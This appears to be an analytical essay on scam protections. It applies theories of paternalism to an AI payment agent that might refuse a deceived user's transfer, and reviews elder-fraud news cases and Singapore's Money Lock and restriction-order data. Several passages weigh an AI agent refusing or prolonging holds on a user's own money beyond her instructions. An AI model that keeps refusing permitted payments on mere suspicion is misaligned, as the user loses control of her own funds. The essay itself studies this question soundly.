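A scam victim will usually pass a test of mental capacity. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, list what assessors look for: whether a person can understand and retain information, reason to a decision and communicate it. The woman can do all this. If her grandson really needed surgery tonight, sending the money tonight would be sensible. Under Gergel and Owen's rule, the agent would therefore have to obey anyone who was deceived but not otherwise impaired. The woman's problem is a false belief,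 which a capacity test won't reveal. A call to the clinic might reveal it, and would be less insulting to her than the test.

Some people reject the capacity condition even in psychiatry. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study in the Netherlands, reports that Dutch law has allowed directives without this condition since 2008, but that few patients complete one and clinicians rarely act on them. Standing and Lawlor would bind a patient who passes the usual capacity test but shows signs of an approaching relapse. They argue that he may be less competent when he refuses treatment than he was when he signed, and that having written a contract for this situation is a reason to require a higher standard of competence for his refusal.

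Standing and Lawlor imagine Ulysses locked to the mast of a ship with an autopilot. Only a controller on shore can release him, by radio, and the controller has agreed not to do so until he is past the Sirens. Ulysses might well pass a capacity test, since he could explain that everyone who tried to reach the Sirens has died on the rocks and that he would like to be the first to succeed. Standing and Lawlor think it would be extreme to insist that the controller must let him go.

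An AI agent is in much the same position as that controller, except that the controller knows where the Sirens are and the agent doesn't know whether there are any. Fear may make the woman somewhat less competent than usual, but a person deceived gently over several months may be as competent as ever. Standing and Lawlor also limit their contracts to patients who have relapsed before and choose a treatment that has already worked for them, whereas someone who sets a payment lock may never have encountered the kind of scam she will face.

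Their way of recognising a genuine change of mind does apply here. They contrast a patient who makes an appointment to cancel his contract with one who renounces it only after the police have arrested him and called his psychiatrist. By the same logic, the agent should accept a cancellation made on an ordinary day with no payment pending and be suspicious of one made in the middle of a request. This test is only rough, since a scammer willing to wait could have her cancel the rule in March and take the money in April.

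### Dementia

The capacity test is much more useful when the user has dementia. Gergel and Owen observe that the law on advance decisions was designed largely for the end of life and for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, in which capacity does not typically come and go. That law rests on precedent autonomy, the idea that the wishes people had while autonomous outrank any they have after losing that autonomy. If the woman no longer understands what a $9,000 transfer is, the agent has a reason to keep to her old rule even if it knows nothing about the surgeon.

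The rule may fit her badly by then. Standing and Lawlor can justify holding Ulysses because he will soon be free to think again, but she won't recover and revise her instructions. A limit she chose in healthy retirement could get in the way once she needs paid care every week. She may also be unable to describe a real emergency well enough to satisfy any check, which makes false refusals more likely. The test in *Binding the Self* still applies, because her values may have changed along with her memory. If she now enjoys giving small presents to visitors, a rule about large transfers is no reason to stop her.

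Someone else therefore needs the power to release the money and to change the rule. In England a person can arrange this in advance through a lasting power of attorney, but she then depends on the honesty of whoever holds it, perhaps the same nephew who might invent an emergency. The agent should not decide for itself that she has lost capacity. Many people with full capacity believe well-made lies, and if the agent treated such a belief as evidence of dementia, she would lose her say whenever she and the agent disagreed.

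### After she has heard the warning

If the woman is competent and has heard the warning and rejected it, soft paternalism no longer justifies refusing her request. Mill's passer-by could seize the man on the bridge only because there was no time to warn him. Feinberg takes Mill to mean that a man who understands the danger and still wants to cross may do so, and Standing and Lawlor describe soft paternalism in the same way. On this view, the agent may hold the $9,000 only long enough to tell her what it suspects and why, which might take ten minutes.

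But a person can hear a warning and not believe it. Feinberg imagines a Mr Roe, who asks for a drug that his doctor says will harm him. In one version Roe replies that the doctor is mistaken. Feinberg thinks the state may still keep the drug from him, because Roe doesn't believe it is harmful and so isn't choosing to be harmed. In another version Roe accepts that the drug may harm him and says the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg finds this more troublesome, but he is reluctant to let the state overrule a considered view of how to live, unless the risk is so unreasonable that it casts doubt on whether Roe is choosing freely.

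The woman who insists that the surgeon is real is like the Roe who contradicts his doctor. If she instead said, "It may well be a trick, but I'd rather lose $9,000 than leave him there," she would be taking the risk knowingly, and a soft paternalist should let her. But a scammer can coach her to say this, so the agent would have to find out whether she means it, perhaps by asking how she would feel next week if the surgeon turned out not to exist.

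Roe's doctor, though, can rely on medical science. No experts can settle whether a particular boy is in a particular clinic, and the grandmother may have heard a voice she is sure is his. If the agent's confidence were enough to justify refusing her, it could call every disagreement ignorance and keep her money indefinitely. Pope accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover hard paternalism, which overrides voluntary choices. If that is true of Roe's case, continuing to refuse after warning her might still be justified, but the agent could no longer claim that it was only doing what she really wanted.

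Much then depends on what the agent has found out. Suppose it has reached the grandson on his usual number and he is at work and well, but she won't believe it because the caller told her that criminals had taken over his phone. The agent now has very good evidence of fraud, and she doesn't want to give her money to a fraudster, just as Mill's man on the unsafe bridge doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill's argument supports refusing her request for as long as she believes the lie. If the agent knows only that the payee is unfamiliar and the story resembles known scams, it knows only that there is a risk, and Mill would have it warn her and then give way. Even very good evidence of fraud may not settle whether the agent should refuse. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg as holding that harm from a less than voluntary choice is always a good reason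 to interfere. Other reasons could still outweigh it.

Her own rule limits the delay to 48 hours. During that time, an agent that can't confirm the emergency can rely on her instruction, even if she now disagrees with how the agent applies the exception. After that, the lock opens under her rule, and an agent that kept refusing on mere suspicion would be imposing a restriction she never chose. Singapore's restriction orders can continue after a victim rejects the warning, but they rest on a statute. She could have authorised a longer hold in advance. Mill would object to an irrevocable hold, since he denies that anyone is free to sell himself into slavery, but that objection doesn't apply to one she can cancel when she isn't facing a supposed emergency.

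The agent also has milder options than refusal. In discussing the sale of poisons, Mill rejects a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because it would sometimes keep honest buyers from getting what they need. He would let the law require the seller to ask what the poison is for and write down the answer, and perhaps require a third person to be present. The agent could likewise record the reason for a payment and ask the woman to bring someone else into the call.

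If the agent refuses, it can decline to send the money and leave her free to go to the bank herself, or it can try to get the bank to freeze her account. Declining is more like refusing to drive the man to the bridge than like seizing him on it, and it takes less evidence to justify. But if she can no longer get to a branch and the agent makes all her payments, declining stops her as completely as a freeze would.

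## Case reports of protections lifted by a false emergency

The woman in the earlier examples tells her agent that her grandson needs an operation. Victims in news and police reports often hide the emergency from their banks, because the scammer has ordered them to keep it secret and given them a different story to tell.

### Ordinary reasons for secret emergencies

Just before Thanksgiving 2025, a man phoned a 76-year-old retiree in Rhode Island and said he was investigating drug trafficking and money laundering. According to KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors*, he knew her late husband's name and occupation, and he showed her, on her phone, a badge, a photo ID and an article about the supposed investigation. He told her she could hire an expensive criminal lawyer or cooperate with him. She cooperated because she thought she would otherwise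 be arrested. After that, he called every morning to ask where she was going and warned her that his team would be watching.

He began with her account at the investment firm Fidelity. He told her to move about $250,000 into her checking account and tell her adviser that she and her family planned to buy real estate. The adviser said Fidelity couldn't approve this without more information about the property, and the plan stalled. The caller then sent her to her local bank, Washington Trust, to draw $70,000 in cash on a home-equity line of credit, a loan against her house. The teller told her the bank didn't give out that much cash and quietly messaged the branch manager, who had known her for years. The manager took her into an office to talk, and the scam ended there with a call to the police. She lost nothing, but was so humiliated that she hasn't told her family how close she came.

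The Fidelity adviser needed only a routine question about the house purchase to stop the transfer, and didn't have to guess that there was a fake investigator. People who are buying a house can usually say where it is and who is selling it.

A claim about home repairs is harder to check. IBTimes UK's *81-Year-Old Outsmarts 'Chase Bank' Scammers After Being Told To Withdraw $9,000*, which retells a New York Times report, describes a customer of a Chase branch in Scarsdale, New York, who told staff she needed $15,000 for home repairs. Scammers had convinced her that her daughter had been in a serious accident and urgently needed money. The bank gave her the cash, which went to the scammers, and nobody could recover it once she realised the truth.

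An agent that examines only the emergencies people declare would have missed this one. But a lie about repairs wouldn't get around the 48-hour rule in the earlier example, which delays a $15,000 payment to an unfamiliar builder unless there is a medical emergency. The victim would have to wait or mention the accident, which would prompt whatever check goes with the exception. This works only if the agent delays every large payment, however harmless the reason sounds. The rule would also have to cover cash, which the Scarsdale customer took.

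Scammers often give their victims an ordinary reason to tell the bank. Kelowna Capital News' *Vernon woman nearly bilked in phone scam* describes a caller who asked a woman in her 80s for $65,000 to bail out her daughter. He warned the woman that if she told anyone, her daughter would lose her bail, and instructed her to say she was repaying a debt if the bank asked.

In Columbus, Ohio, a man posing as a sheriff told a woman in her sixties that she would go to jail for missing jury duty unless she fed cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk, according to AARP. She asked her bank for $15,000 in cash, saying it was to buy her husband a boat, and turned down a cashier's check and a wire transfer. The branch manager, India Pitts, asked about the boat, but the woman couldn't describe the purchase. After about 20 minutes of conversation, she began to reveal the real story. Pitts then asked her to fetch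 her phone from the car, where the scammer had been waiting on hold for 40 minutes, and the woman began to wonder why the police would still be on the line. She wasn't completely sure it was a scam until she went to the local police station and learned that there was no warrant.

### A freeze that ended with a waiver

Other victims keep believing the false story for weeks. In April 2025 a Singaporean in her 40s, whom the press calls Sabrina, got a call supposedly from Air China about tickets she had bought and cancelled. The Star's *Singapore woman gave S$250,000 to scammers despite frozen bank accounts, police advice* (2025) reports that the caller suggested someone had stolen her identity and put her through to the "Shanghai police", where a supposed officer told her she was one of more than 400 suspects in a money-laundering case. She could stay in Singapore if she reported to him daily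 and told nobody, including her family. Stomp's *You feel like you will lose everything* adds that she had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and send her location and photos of herself every two hours.

Two weeks later the officer told her that she faced arrest that evening and deportation to China. The callers also warned her that her child would end up in an orphanage. A supposed supervisor then said she could prove her innocence by handing over all her money in cash. She was to tell her banks that she was addicted to gambling and had debts to settle. A gambling debt would explain why a customer was upset, in a hurry and reluctant to give details.

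The banks froze her accounts anyway and alerted the police's Anti-Scam Centre. An officer there phoned her, but she didn't trust him because her callers had claimed that some officers were spies for criminal syndicates. She got the money out after another two weeks, once she had filed a police report stating "I'm not a scam victim" and signed a waiver releasing the banks from responsibility. She carried S$250,000 in a backpack to a park and gave it to a stranger.

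The banks had imposed this freeze, but a lock she had set for herself would have failed in the same way if it had the same release procedure. The police report recorded what she believed, and the waiver settled who would bear the loss, so a deceived customer can sign both in good faith. Neither document required anyone to check whether the Shanghai police were really investigating her.

Sabrina recovered the money largely by luck. The man in the park was another victim, who was collecting cash to clear his own name, and he went to the police after reading about similar scams online. When an officer called to tell her the truth, she didn't believe him either until she rang the official police hotline to check his identity. If she had used that separate channel a few weeks earlier, she might have learned that the Anti-Scam Centre officer was genuine.

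Singapore has since given its police the power to restrict the accounts of people in her position. Sabrina told reporters that such measures are necessary, but she questioned how well they would work. "There will always be a way out," she said, and she worried that people who really need their money could suffer. Another Singaporean, a woman in her 30s, told the bank OCBC that a suspicious S$20,000 transfer was a loan to a friend. She lost S$330,000 to a man from a dating app despite repeated warnings from the bank and the police, according to New Straits Times' *Woman loses S$330,000 to scam despite repeated bank, police warnings* (2024).

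### When the bank is supposed to be the danger

In a "safe account" scam, the invented emergency is that the account's protection has failed. The caller claims that criminals have got into the victim's account and that she must move her money somewhere safer. She may have locked her savings because she is careful with them, and the caller's story makes unlocking them seem like the careful thing to do.

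IBTimes UK also describes an 81-year-old widow who banked at the same Scarsdale branch. Someone posing as Chase phoned her about three transfers of $1,000 each. She hadn't made them, so the caller put her through to "Michael", who told her that criminals were targeting her account and that the bank had created a new one for her. She went to the branch to transfer $9,000 into it. The teller, Karen Battista, couldn't find a new account in her name, so she asked for the number and found that it belonged to a man's account. The customer then said that Michael was still on the phone, and Battista told her to hang up.

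Battista could check a claim in the story against the bank's own records, so she didn't have to judge whether the customer was frightened or lying. She could do this only because the money was going to an account at Chase. A cash withdrawal has no receiving account to check. In April 2026, a caller posing as Bank of America told a 75-year-old woman in Larchmont, New York, to withdraw $25,000 in cash. He said her account had been hacked, possibly by someone inside the bank, so she mustn't tell the staff why she wanted the money. He also said a representative would collect the cash from her home and put it in a secure account.

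She withdrew the cash but grew uneasy and went to a neighbour, who called 911, according to IBTimes UK's *75-Year-Old Turns The Tables On 'Bank of America' Scammers*. The police asked her to keep the callers on the phone and let the collection go ahead. One officer stayed in the house with her, and the others moved in when she said "goodbye" loudly. *Two men charged with targeting 75‑year‑old Larchmont woman in $25,000 scam attempt* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the police arrested two men and nobody lost any money.

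A caller who blames an insider prepares the victim to distrust the people who are likely to warn her. Annette Manes, an 84-year-old widow in New York State, lost more than $1 million after men posing as Chase's fraud department claimed that a Chase employee had stolen her account details. According to Gomez (2023), they had her withdraw hundred-dollar bills and keep them until an agent could pick them up. A scammer could similarly tell a user that hackers control her AI agent. If she believes him, she may take the agent's warnings as proof that he is right.

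But the agent can take this kind of emergency seriously by tightening the lock. If criminals really have got into her account, she needs the bank to freeze it, and paying the balance to somebody else won't help her. A tighter lock protects her if the claim is true, and she loses very little if it is false.

Linda Samuel, an 83-year-old in Missouri, told AARP about a man called Alex who claimed to be from the Federal Trade Commission. He said that her Social Security number was compromised and that he needed $25,000 from her to catch a criminal, who might work at her bank. She avoided her usual branch, where everyone knew her, and went to another. An assistant manager there, who had gone to school with one of her grandsons, couldn't find any record of the intended recipient. The next day she told a teller at a second branch that the money was "to help purchase inventory", and again left without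 it. Alex, who stayed on the phone nearly the whole time, sent her to a third branch to ask for only $15,000. Staff there said that they didn't have enough cash and that they thought it was a scam.

Two of these employees had told her they couldn't withhold her own money, so they could do little except ask questions and stall. But the branches had warned one another, and the manager of her usual branch phoned her daughter, whose name was on the account. The daughter knew at once that the story about inventory was false, because her mother would never give that much to someone starting a business. She and her brother still had to talk to their mother for at least ten minutes before she told them about Alex.

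Chase refused to send another elderly customer's wire transfer at one branch but authorised a larger one, for $231,000, the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Chase let an elderly customer wire more than $600,000* (2022).

### Cash, cards and a lift to the bank

Scammers who can't get money one way often try another. When Fidelity wouldn't release the Rhode Island woman's investments, her caller turned to a loan against her house, which a lock on her savings wouldn't have prevented.

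The Singapore Police Force's *Swift Intervention And Recovery By Anti-Scam Centre And OCBC* (2025) describes a scam against a 64-year-old woman in Singapore. In June 2025 a supposed credit bureau told her that someone had taken out three loans in her name, and a fake police officer then told her that she was a suspect in a money-laundering case. Over two days she lost S$475,000 in five transactions from several banks. On the second day the scammer sent her to an OCBC branch to withdraw another S$300,000 in cash. Staff called in the Anti-Scam Centre because she gave inconsistent reasons for the withdrawal and seemed to be taking instructions from her phone. The centre's officers persuaded her that it was a scam.

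The police don't explain why the scammer moved on to cash, but they say more victims are being pressured to hand over cash and valuables in person, according to Stomp. We would expect this if banks had made transfers harder, but Sabrina's callers wanted cash from the start, and these reports can't establish the cause.

Some scammers get victims to hand over access to their money rather than the money itself. In March 2026 a 71-year-old woman in Singapore got a call from a man claiming to represent M1, a phone company. He said somebody had misused her identity to sign up for an iPhone package, and that she could pay $800 to $1,000 or cancel. She chose to cancel, and he passed her to people posing as Monetary Authority of Singapore officials. Believing she was helping an investigation, she handed over her bank card and PIN as instructed and read out the one-time passwords sent to her phone.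 According to the Singapore Police Force's *Swift Police Intervention Prevented Loss In Government Officials Impersonation Scam* (2026), she then realised what had happened and reported it. While investigating, officers found valuables belonging to a 69-year-old woman. They contacted her the same day and convinced her that she was a victim too.

The police don't mention whether the 71-year-old had locked any of her savings. A lock might not have helped much, because UOB's customers unlock money at a cash machine. That keeps out a thief who has only stolen a password, but perhaps not a courier who has the card and PIN.

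Requiring the owner to come in person isn't a complete safeguard either. Callers told an 86-year-old woman with dementia in Cincinnati that her grandson was in jail after a car crash and that his lawyer needed $8,500 for bail. They swore her to secrecy. She doesn't drive, so they sent someone to take her to the bank. She withdrew $10,000 and handed it over. IBTimes UK's *86-Year-Old With Dementia Scammed Out of $10K*, which draws on an interview by the local station WLWT, doesn't record what she told the teller. Her daughter wanted to know why the bank hadn't looked more closely at such an unusual withdrawal. The family has since had the account restricted so that she can withdraw money only with one of her five children present.

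Dementia also lets a scammer reuse the same emergency. In CTV News' *Police issue warning after senior with dementia loses $600K*, a police officer said that an Ontario woman lost $600,000 because she couldn't remember the previous day's call, so each one was a new crisis to her. An agent that kept a record of earlier releases would have noticed the repetition. A cap on the total it could release for emergencies would have limited the loss even if it hadn't noticed.

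### Relatives and carers who invent a need

A stranger who fabricates an emergency has to keep the victim's family from finding out, but a dishonest relative or carer may be the person the bank would phone to confirm the story.

April Richardson, a carer in England, looked after a woman with advancing dementia and befriended her husband. She told him that she had cancer and needed money for several things, including an urgent trip to New York for private treatment. According to the City of London Police, she also messaged him posing as "Sonia", a cancer nurse, and pleaded for help with the last months of Richardson's life. Between September 2018 and July 2022 she received 202 payments from the couple's account, about one a week, averaging £718 and totalling more than £143,000. The couple's children found out only when the council asked for bank statements to assess what their mother could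 pay towards a care home. Richardson received a suspended sentence for fraud.

A lock that delays payments of more than £1,000 to new payees would have done little to stop her. The payments she received averaged less than that, and after the first one she was no longer a new payee. A £5,000 limit on what any one person could receive in a year would have stopped payments of this size after about seven weeks.

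Richardson could supply her own witness because the husband had no independent way to reach the nurse. Even a careful agent would have had trouble checking the story, since a hospital wouldn't normally tell a client's family whether their carer had cancer. The agent could instead have offered to pay the clinic directly. That wouldn't have helped with her other requests, such as beds for her sons and a phone for job-hunting, which were ordinary enough that she didn't need an emergency to make them.

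In Georgia, Vickie Long got large sums from her mother for cancer treatment that was also fictitious. WSB-TV reports that after relatives and Adult Protective Services, the state agency that investigates abuse of vulnerable adults, stopped the payments, Long used her mother's ID to take money from the mother's checking and savings accounts. Her mother lost her home and about $200,000. A judge sentenced Long to 30 years, the first 15 in confinement, according to WHIO-TV (2025). The family had stopped the mother from giving money away, but someone impersonating her could still withdraw it from her accounts.

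According to a Federal Reserve document, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit distinguishes elder theft, committed by someone the victim trusts, from elder scams, committed by strangers. The difference affects whom a bank or an agent should call. A relative is often the best person to expose a stranger's lie, as Linda Samuel's daughter did. But another Georgia woman's son, who held her power of attorney, stole $1.35 million from her over three years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If her bank had become suspicious and called the person managing her affairs, it would have reached the thief. The Cincinnati family's arrangement carries a similar risk, because one dishonest child out of the five could empty the account.

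### Cases that never become reports

These cases show that scammers coach victims to tell cover stories and that bank staff sometimes recognize those stories as false. They can't show what share of customers who say they are withdrawing $15,000 for home repairs are victims of fraud, though it is presumably small.

Published cases are also unrepresentative. Police forces publicise money they have saved or recovered. AARP tells the Columbus story to promote BankSafe, its training programme for bank staff, which Pitts had taken. Newspapers prefer large losses and narrow escapes. Attempts that fail in the first minute rarely make the news unless someone plays along, as Chris Neal did in WCPO's *We caught a scammer demanding $15,000 from a Brown County grandma*. Neal knew at once that the caller wasn't her grandson because he called her "Grandma" instead of "Mamaw".

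Theft by relatives and carers is probably even more under-reported than theft by strangers. According to AARP's *Responding to the Pandemic-Era Uptick in Financial Exploitation* (2022), 87.5% of older victims don't report the theft when the culprit is someone they trust, compared with 33% when it is a stranger. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the report also cites a New York study in which only one victim in 42 went to the authorities, which is hard to reconcile with two-thirds of strangers' victims coming forward. But it is plausible that people are more reluctant to report a relative than a stranger.

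Published accounts can also get details wrong. The Cincinnati story depends heavily on the memory of a woman with dementia. In IBTimes UK's version of the Scarsdale case, "Michael" both sends the widow to a branch and tries to discourage her from going to one. Checking such stories properly takes time and money. In *Two Americas, one bank branch, and $50,000 cash*, McKenzie describes spending a year and several thousand dollars on a magazine's account of a single large cash withdrawal. He came to doubt the account less as he learned more about the context.

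These reports include almost no false refusals. Newspapers are unlikely to report on a customer whose bank delays $15,000 for a real roof repair, or on one who gives up after too many questions. Fidelity would presumably have asked an honest house buyer for the same information about the property. She might have supplied it in five minutes, or she might have lost the house because of the delay.

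## Records of locks, holds and restriction orders in use

Official records cover many more people than news reports do, but they also leave out a good deal. Singapore has published figures on several protections. Customers there can lock their own savings, banks can hold a suspicious payment for a day, and the police can freeze the accounts of someone who refuses to believe they are dealing with a scammer.

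Money Lock began in November 2023 at the three large local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB. By January 2024, about 38,000 people had locked S$3.2 billion, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore's 'Money Lock' Safeguards S$3.2 Billion Across 38,000 Bank Accounts* (2024). By 30 June 2026, about 589,000 users had locked almost S$49 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The average was about S$83,000 per user, much the same as in early 2024, so the total grew because more people used the lock.

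Customers aged 50 and over made up less than half (44%) of Money Lock users in early 2024, and those under 30 made up 15%, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Oral reply to Parliamentary Question on Shared Responsibility Framework and Money Lock* (2024).

### How customers unlock their money

Customers can lock money with a few taps in a banking app, but unlocking it takes more effort. At launch, DBS and UOB customers had to visit a branch to unlock their money, while OCBC customers could use a branch or a cash machine, according to The Paypers' *DBS, OCBC and UOB announce new money locking features*. DBS customers can now unlock money with a card at more than 1,200 machines, according to DBS's *Lock your money like you lock your valuables*.

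Standard Chartered still requires a branch visit, while HL Bank lets customers either visit a branch or call a phone line, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Citibank's *Money Lock* also describes a phone option, in which staff call the customer back and cancel her request if they can't reach her in three attempts. Trust Bank customers don't have to leave home, because they can tap their card against their phone and enter a six-digit key, according to the bank's *Introducing Trust Lock* (2025).

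| Bank | How to unlock | Waiting time | Amount unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCBC, customers in Singapore | Cash machine or branch | None | All of it |
| OCBC, customers living abroad | Written request in the app, then a phone call | Up to 4 working days for the call | All of it |
| Citibank | Cash machine | None | All of it |
| Citibank | Phone request, then a call back | Up to 2 days for the call | All of it |
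| Standard Chartered | Branch | Same day | All of it |
| HL Bank | Branch or phone | By the next working day | All of it |
| Trust Bank | App, card and key | 12 hours | The locked savings pot |

These procedures check the customer's identity but don't require her to explain why she wants the money. A teller at Standard Chartered may ask anyway, as branch staff did in several of the American cases. A cash machine will unlock the savings for anyone with the right card and PIN, including a customer who is on the phone with someone posing as a police officer.

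Most of the banks also require customers to unlock the whole locked amount at once. A customer with S$83,000 locked who needs S$3,000 for a hospital deposit has to unlock all S$83,000 and then relock S$80,000. If a scammer invented the emergency, the scammer can now try to take all of it, within any transfer limits she has set. In the earlier worked example, a cap on the amount released reduced the owner's losses more than a fairly good check on her story did, and these locks have no such cap. Trust Bank's customers can approximate one by splitting their savings among up to five pots and locking each.

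OCBC warns customers who live abroad not to use the lock unless they can wait at least four working days for their money.

### Thefts of locked money

In a February 2024 reply to Parliament, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore 3 Local Banks DBS, OCBC & UOB Money Lock Feature* (2024), Singapore's government said there had been "no reports of phishing or malware scams involving funds under Money Lock". Fintech News Singapore reported this much more broadly, as no fraud of any kind. The government's statement would still be true if someone had unlocked her savings at a cash machine and sent them to a fake police officer, because that scam involves neither phishing nor malware. In the same reply, the government acknowledged that most scam victims transfer the money willingly.

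The statement also covered only about three months. Singapore has roughly six million residents, and its police recorded 26,563 scams in the first half of 2024. If lock users fell for scams as often as everyone else, 40,000 of them would have fallen for about 90 scams of all kinds in three months. In most of those, the victim would have made the payment herself, so perhaps 20 thieves would have had a chance to test the lock. It is encouraging that none got through, but one would expect that from a lock that nobody can open online.

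The police brief of August 2026 has newer figures for take-up, but its entry on Money Lock doesn't repeat the earlier claim or count thefts of locked money. The claim may still be true, but the published figures don't show whether it is. The most likely exceptions are thefts by couriers who have the owner's card and PIN, a method the police describe as a continuing trend.

In September 2024, OCBC reported the first known case of the lock keeping money from thieves. *Phish head curry* (2024), in The Star, calls the customer Kelly. She was a retiree in her mid-60s who tried to order fish head curry from a Facebook advertisement. The seller talked her through switching off her phone's security settings so that she could install what he said was a delivery app. The app was malware, and over the next few hours the thieves took about S$33,000. They couldn't take the S$110,000 or more that she had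 locked earlier in the year.

The next day, a man called her from a number they had saved in her contacts as "Police Station" and told her she was involved in a case. He recited her bank details to convince her he was genuine. Her son, sitting beside her, took the phone and ended the call. The lock had kept out the people who controlled her phone, but it would have opened for her at a cash machine if the caller had persuaded her to go to one.

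Kelly's case illustrates why the lock's effect is hard to measure, since she had been warning her friends about scams before she fell for one. People who lock their savings are probably more careful than average in other ways, and they might lose less to scammers even without a lock. The bias could also run the other way if people lock their money after they have already been scammed once. Comparing users with non-users can't separate these effects from the effect of the lock.

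### Payments that victims make themselves

Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier, according to the Singapore Police Force. The banks designed Money Lock to protect against thieves who take over an account, and those cases are among the remaining fifth. Alvin Tan, a minister of state, told Parliament in 2024 that bank safeguards alone couldn't deal with payments that customers authorise (Lim, *Safeguarding Bank Customers*, 2024).

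The 80.8% is a share of cases, not of money, and many of the cases did not involve emergencies. The largest category was online shopping, with 3,865 cases, including hundreds in which people were trying to buy Pokémon cards, and an average loss of S$2,160.

Fabricated emergencies are more common in the 1,363 cases in which scammers posed as government officials. The emergency is usually a money-laundering investigation, as in Sabrina's case. The average loss was S$66,643, and 40.8% of the victims were aged 65 or over.

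Across all types of scam, people of that age made up 14.4% of victims and lost an average of S$42,347 each, more than any other age group and up from S$35,374 a year earlier. Together, they lost about a quarter of the reported total. A few very large losses raise such averages; the median loss for victims of all ages was only S$1,350.

A lock might still help some of these people. When UOB launched the lock, it said the lock would protect customers from reacting impulsively to a scammer's demands, according to Mothership (2023). A trip to a cash machine may give some victims time to think or to run into someone who asks what they are doing. But callers now send victims to cash machines. In at least 68 cases from April 2026, victims followed instructions to transfer or deposit money at a machine, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory on government officials impersonation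 scams involving cash transfers* (2026). They lost at least S$5.4 million, or about S$79,000 each. Once a victim is at the machine with her card, the caller can also tell her to unlock her savings.

Another 391 cases in the first half of 2026 began with a hijacked WhatsApp account. Posing as the owner, the scammer asked the owner's contacts for money, either as an emergency loan or by claiming trouble with a bank transfer. Most victims discovered the scam only when they checked with the real owner. The danger for an AI agent is that the request comes from a number the user has known for years. A reply asking whether the emergency is real would only reach the scammer, so the agent would have to check through a separate channel, such as an ordinary phone call.

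These losses are usually small. The average loss in the police category that includes the WhatsApp cases is S$6,698, but a single cryptocurrency theft makes up more than half of the total. Without it, the average is about S$3,000. Many people would leave that much unlocked for everyday spending, so the lock would not protect them from a loss of that size.

Reported scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of people using Money Lock rose. The lock may have contributed to the fall, but over the same period the government also ordered technology companies to act against impersonators, introduced caning for scammers and cut off thousands of phone lines. Nobody can tell from the totals which of these measures reduced losses. Reported losses could also have fallen because fewer victims went to the police.

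### Restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, covers people who won't accept that they are victims. According to Malay Mail (2025), designated officers from the police and the Commercial Affairs Department, which investigates financial crime, can restrict someone's accounts if they reasonably believe she may send money to a scammer. The order must also be necessary to protect her. Officers must consider how long they, her relatives or others such as charities would need to reduce the risk, according to the text of the Act published by LawPlayer.

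An order forbids a bank to let the person it protects transfer or withdraw money from any of her accounts or draw on credit, according to LawPlayer's *Meaning and scope of restriction orders*. It therefore also covers borrowing, which a scammer can still have a victim do when only her savings are locked. The police send the order to the seven major retail banks by default, according to The Nation's *Singapore passes Bill to control scam victims' accounts, covers cheating cases*, so she can't get round it by using her account at another of them. She can still use a cryptocurrency exchange or an electronic wallet. When asked about these in Parliament, the minister Sun Xueling agreed that they were a risk but chose to start more narrowly, according to her *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (2025).

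A restriction order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, to a total of about six months. They can also cancel it early if they decide that the account holder is no longer at risk. The account holder, or anyone who shares an account with them, can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*.

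A person under a restriction order who needs money for food or bills can apply to the police, who can vary the order to allow a particular transfer (LawPlayer, *Duration, cancellation, variation and extension of restriction order*). The police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved it for all ten.

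Under this exception, the police release only the amount a customer needs, for a purpose they have considered, whereas Money Lock lets her unlock all her savings at a cash machine once she proves who she is. An officer has to consider every request, which is manageable for 12 people. A member of Parliament asked whether banks could instead set spending limits or let regular bill payments continue. The ministry replied that this would require major changes to the banks' systems and that it had decided not to prioritise it.

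The ministry says it handles requests for legitimate expenses quickly, but it doesn't say how long they take. A process that is fast enough for a bill, which can usually wait a day or two, may be much too slow for someone who needs to pay a clinic at midnight. Ten approved requests for everyday money are little evidence of how well the process would work for an urgent one.

According to Malay Mail, the law was meant to "buy the police more time to engage and convince" victims. Of the three orders that had ended by mid-February, one ended because the police decided that the person was out of danger. The other two ran for the maximum time and expired before the police had convinced the victims.

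One of them was a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk save his business. Over about three years she had sent roughly S$600,000 to scammers who used AI to impersonate him on video calls, according to AsiaOne's *Elon Musk 'needed' her to save his business*. She usually sent S$1,000 or S$2,000 at a time so the bank wouldn't notice. In April 2025 Standard Chartered noticed her trying to send S$67,000, and the police contacted her family. She still wouldn't believe them, and in July she became the first person to receive an order.

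She then called an estate agent to sell the family home. When her husband refused, she told him she wanted a divorce after 50 years of marriage. Late in 2025 doctors diagnosed her with psychosis, and her daughters activated a lasting power of attorney that lets them manage her finances. The order ended on 5 January 2026. She still believes in the man she calls Musk and talks to him.

Her 83-year-old husband had heart valve surgery that month. One of the daughters said he might not have been able to have it without the order, according to Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026). The daughter's fear is reasonable given her mother's record and attempt to sell the flat, though nobody can be sure how much her mother would have sent in those six months. Although the delay never corrected the mother's false belief, it helped because her family used the time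 to put a longer-lasting protection in place, which they could do only because a power of attorney already existed for them to activate.

In another case, a man in his 70s had put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app. A police officer spent more than two weeks trying to persuade him before issuing an order in November 2025. He was finally convinced in January, when he tried to withdraw some of the S$80,000 profit the app showed and couldn't.

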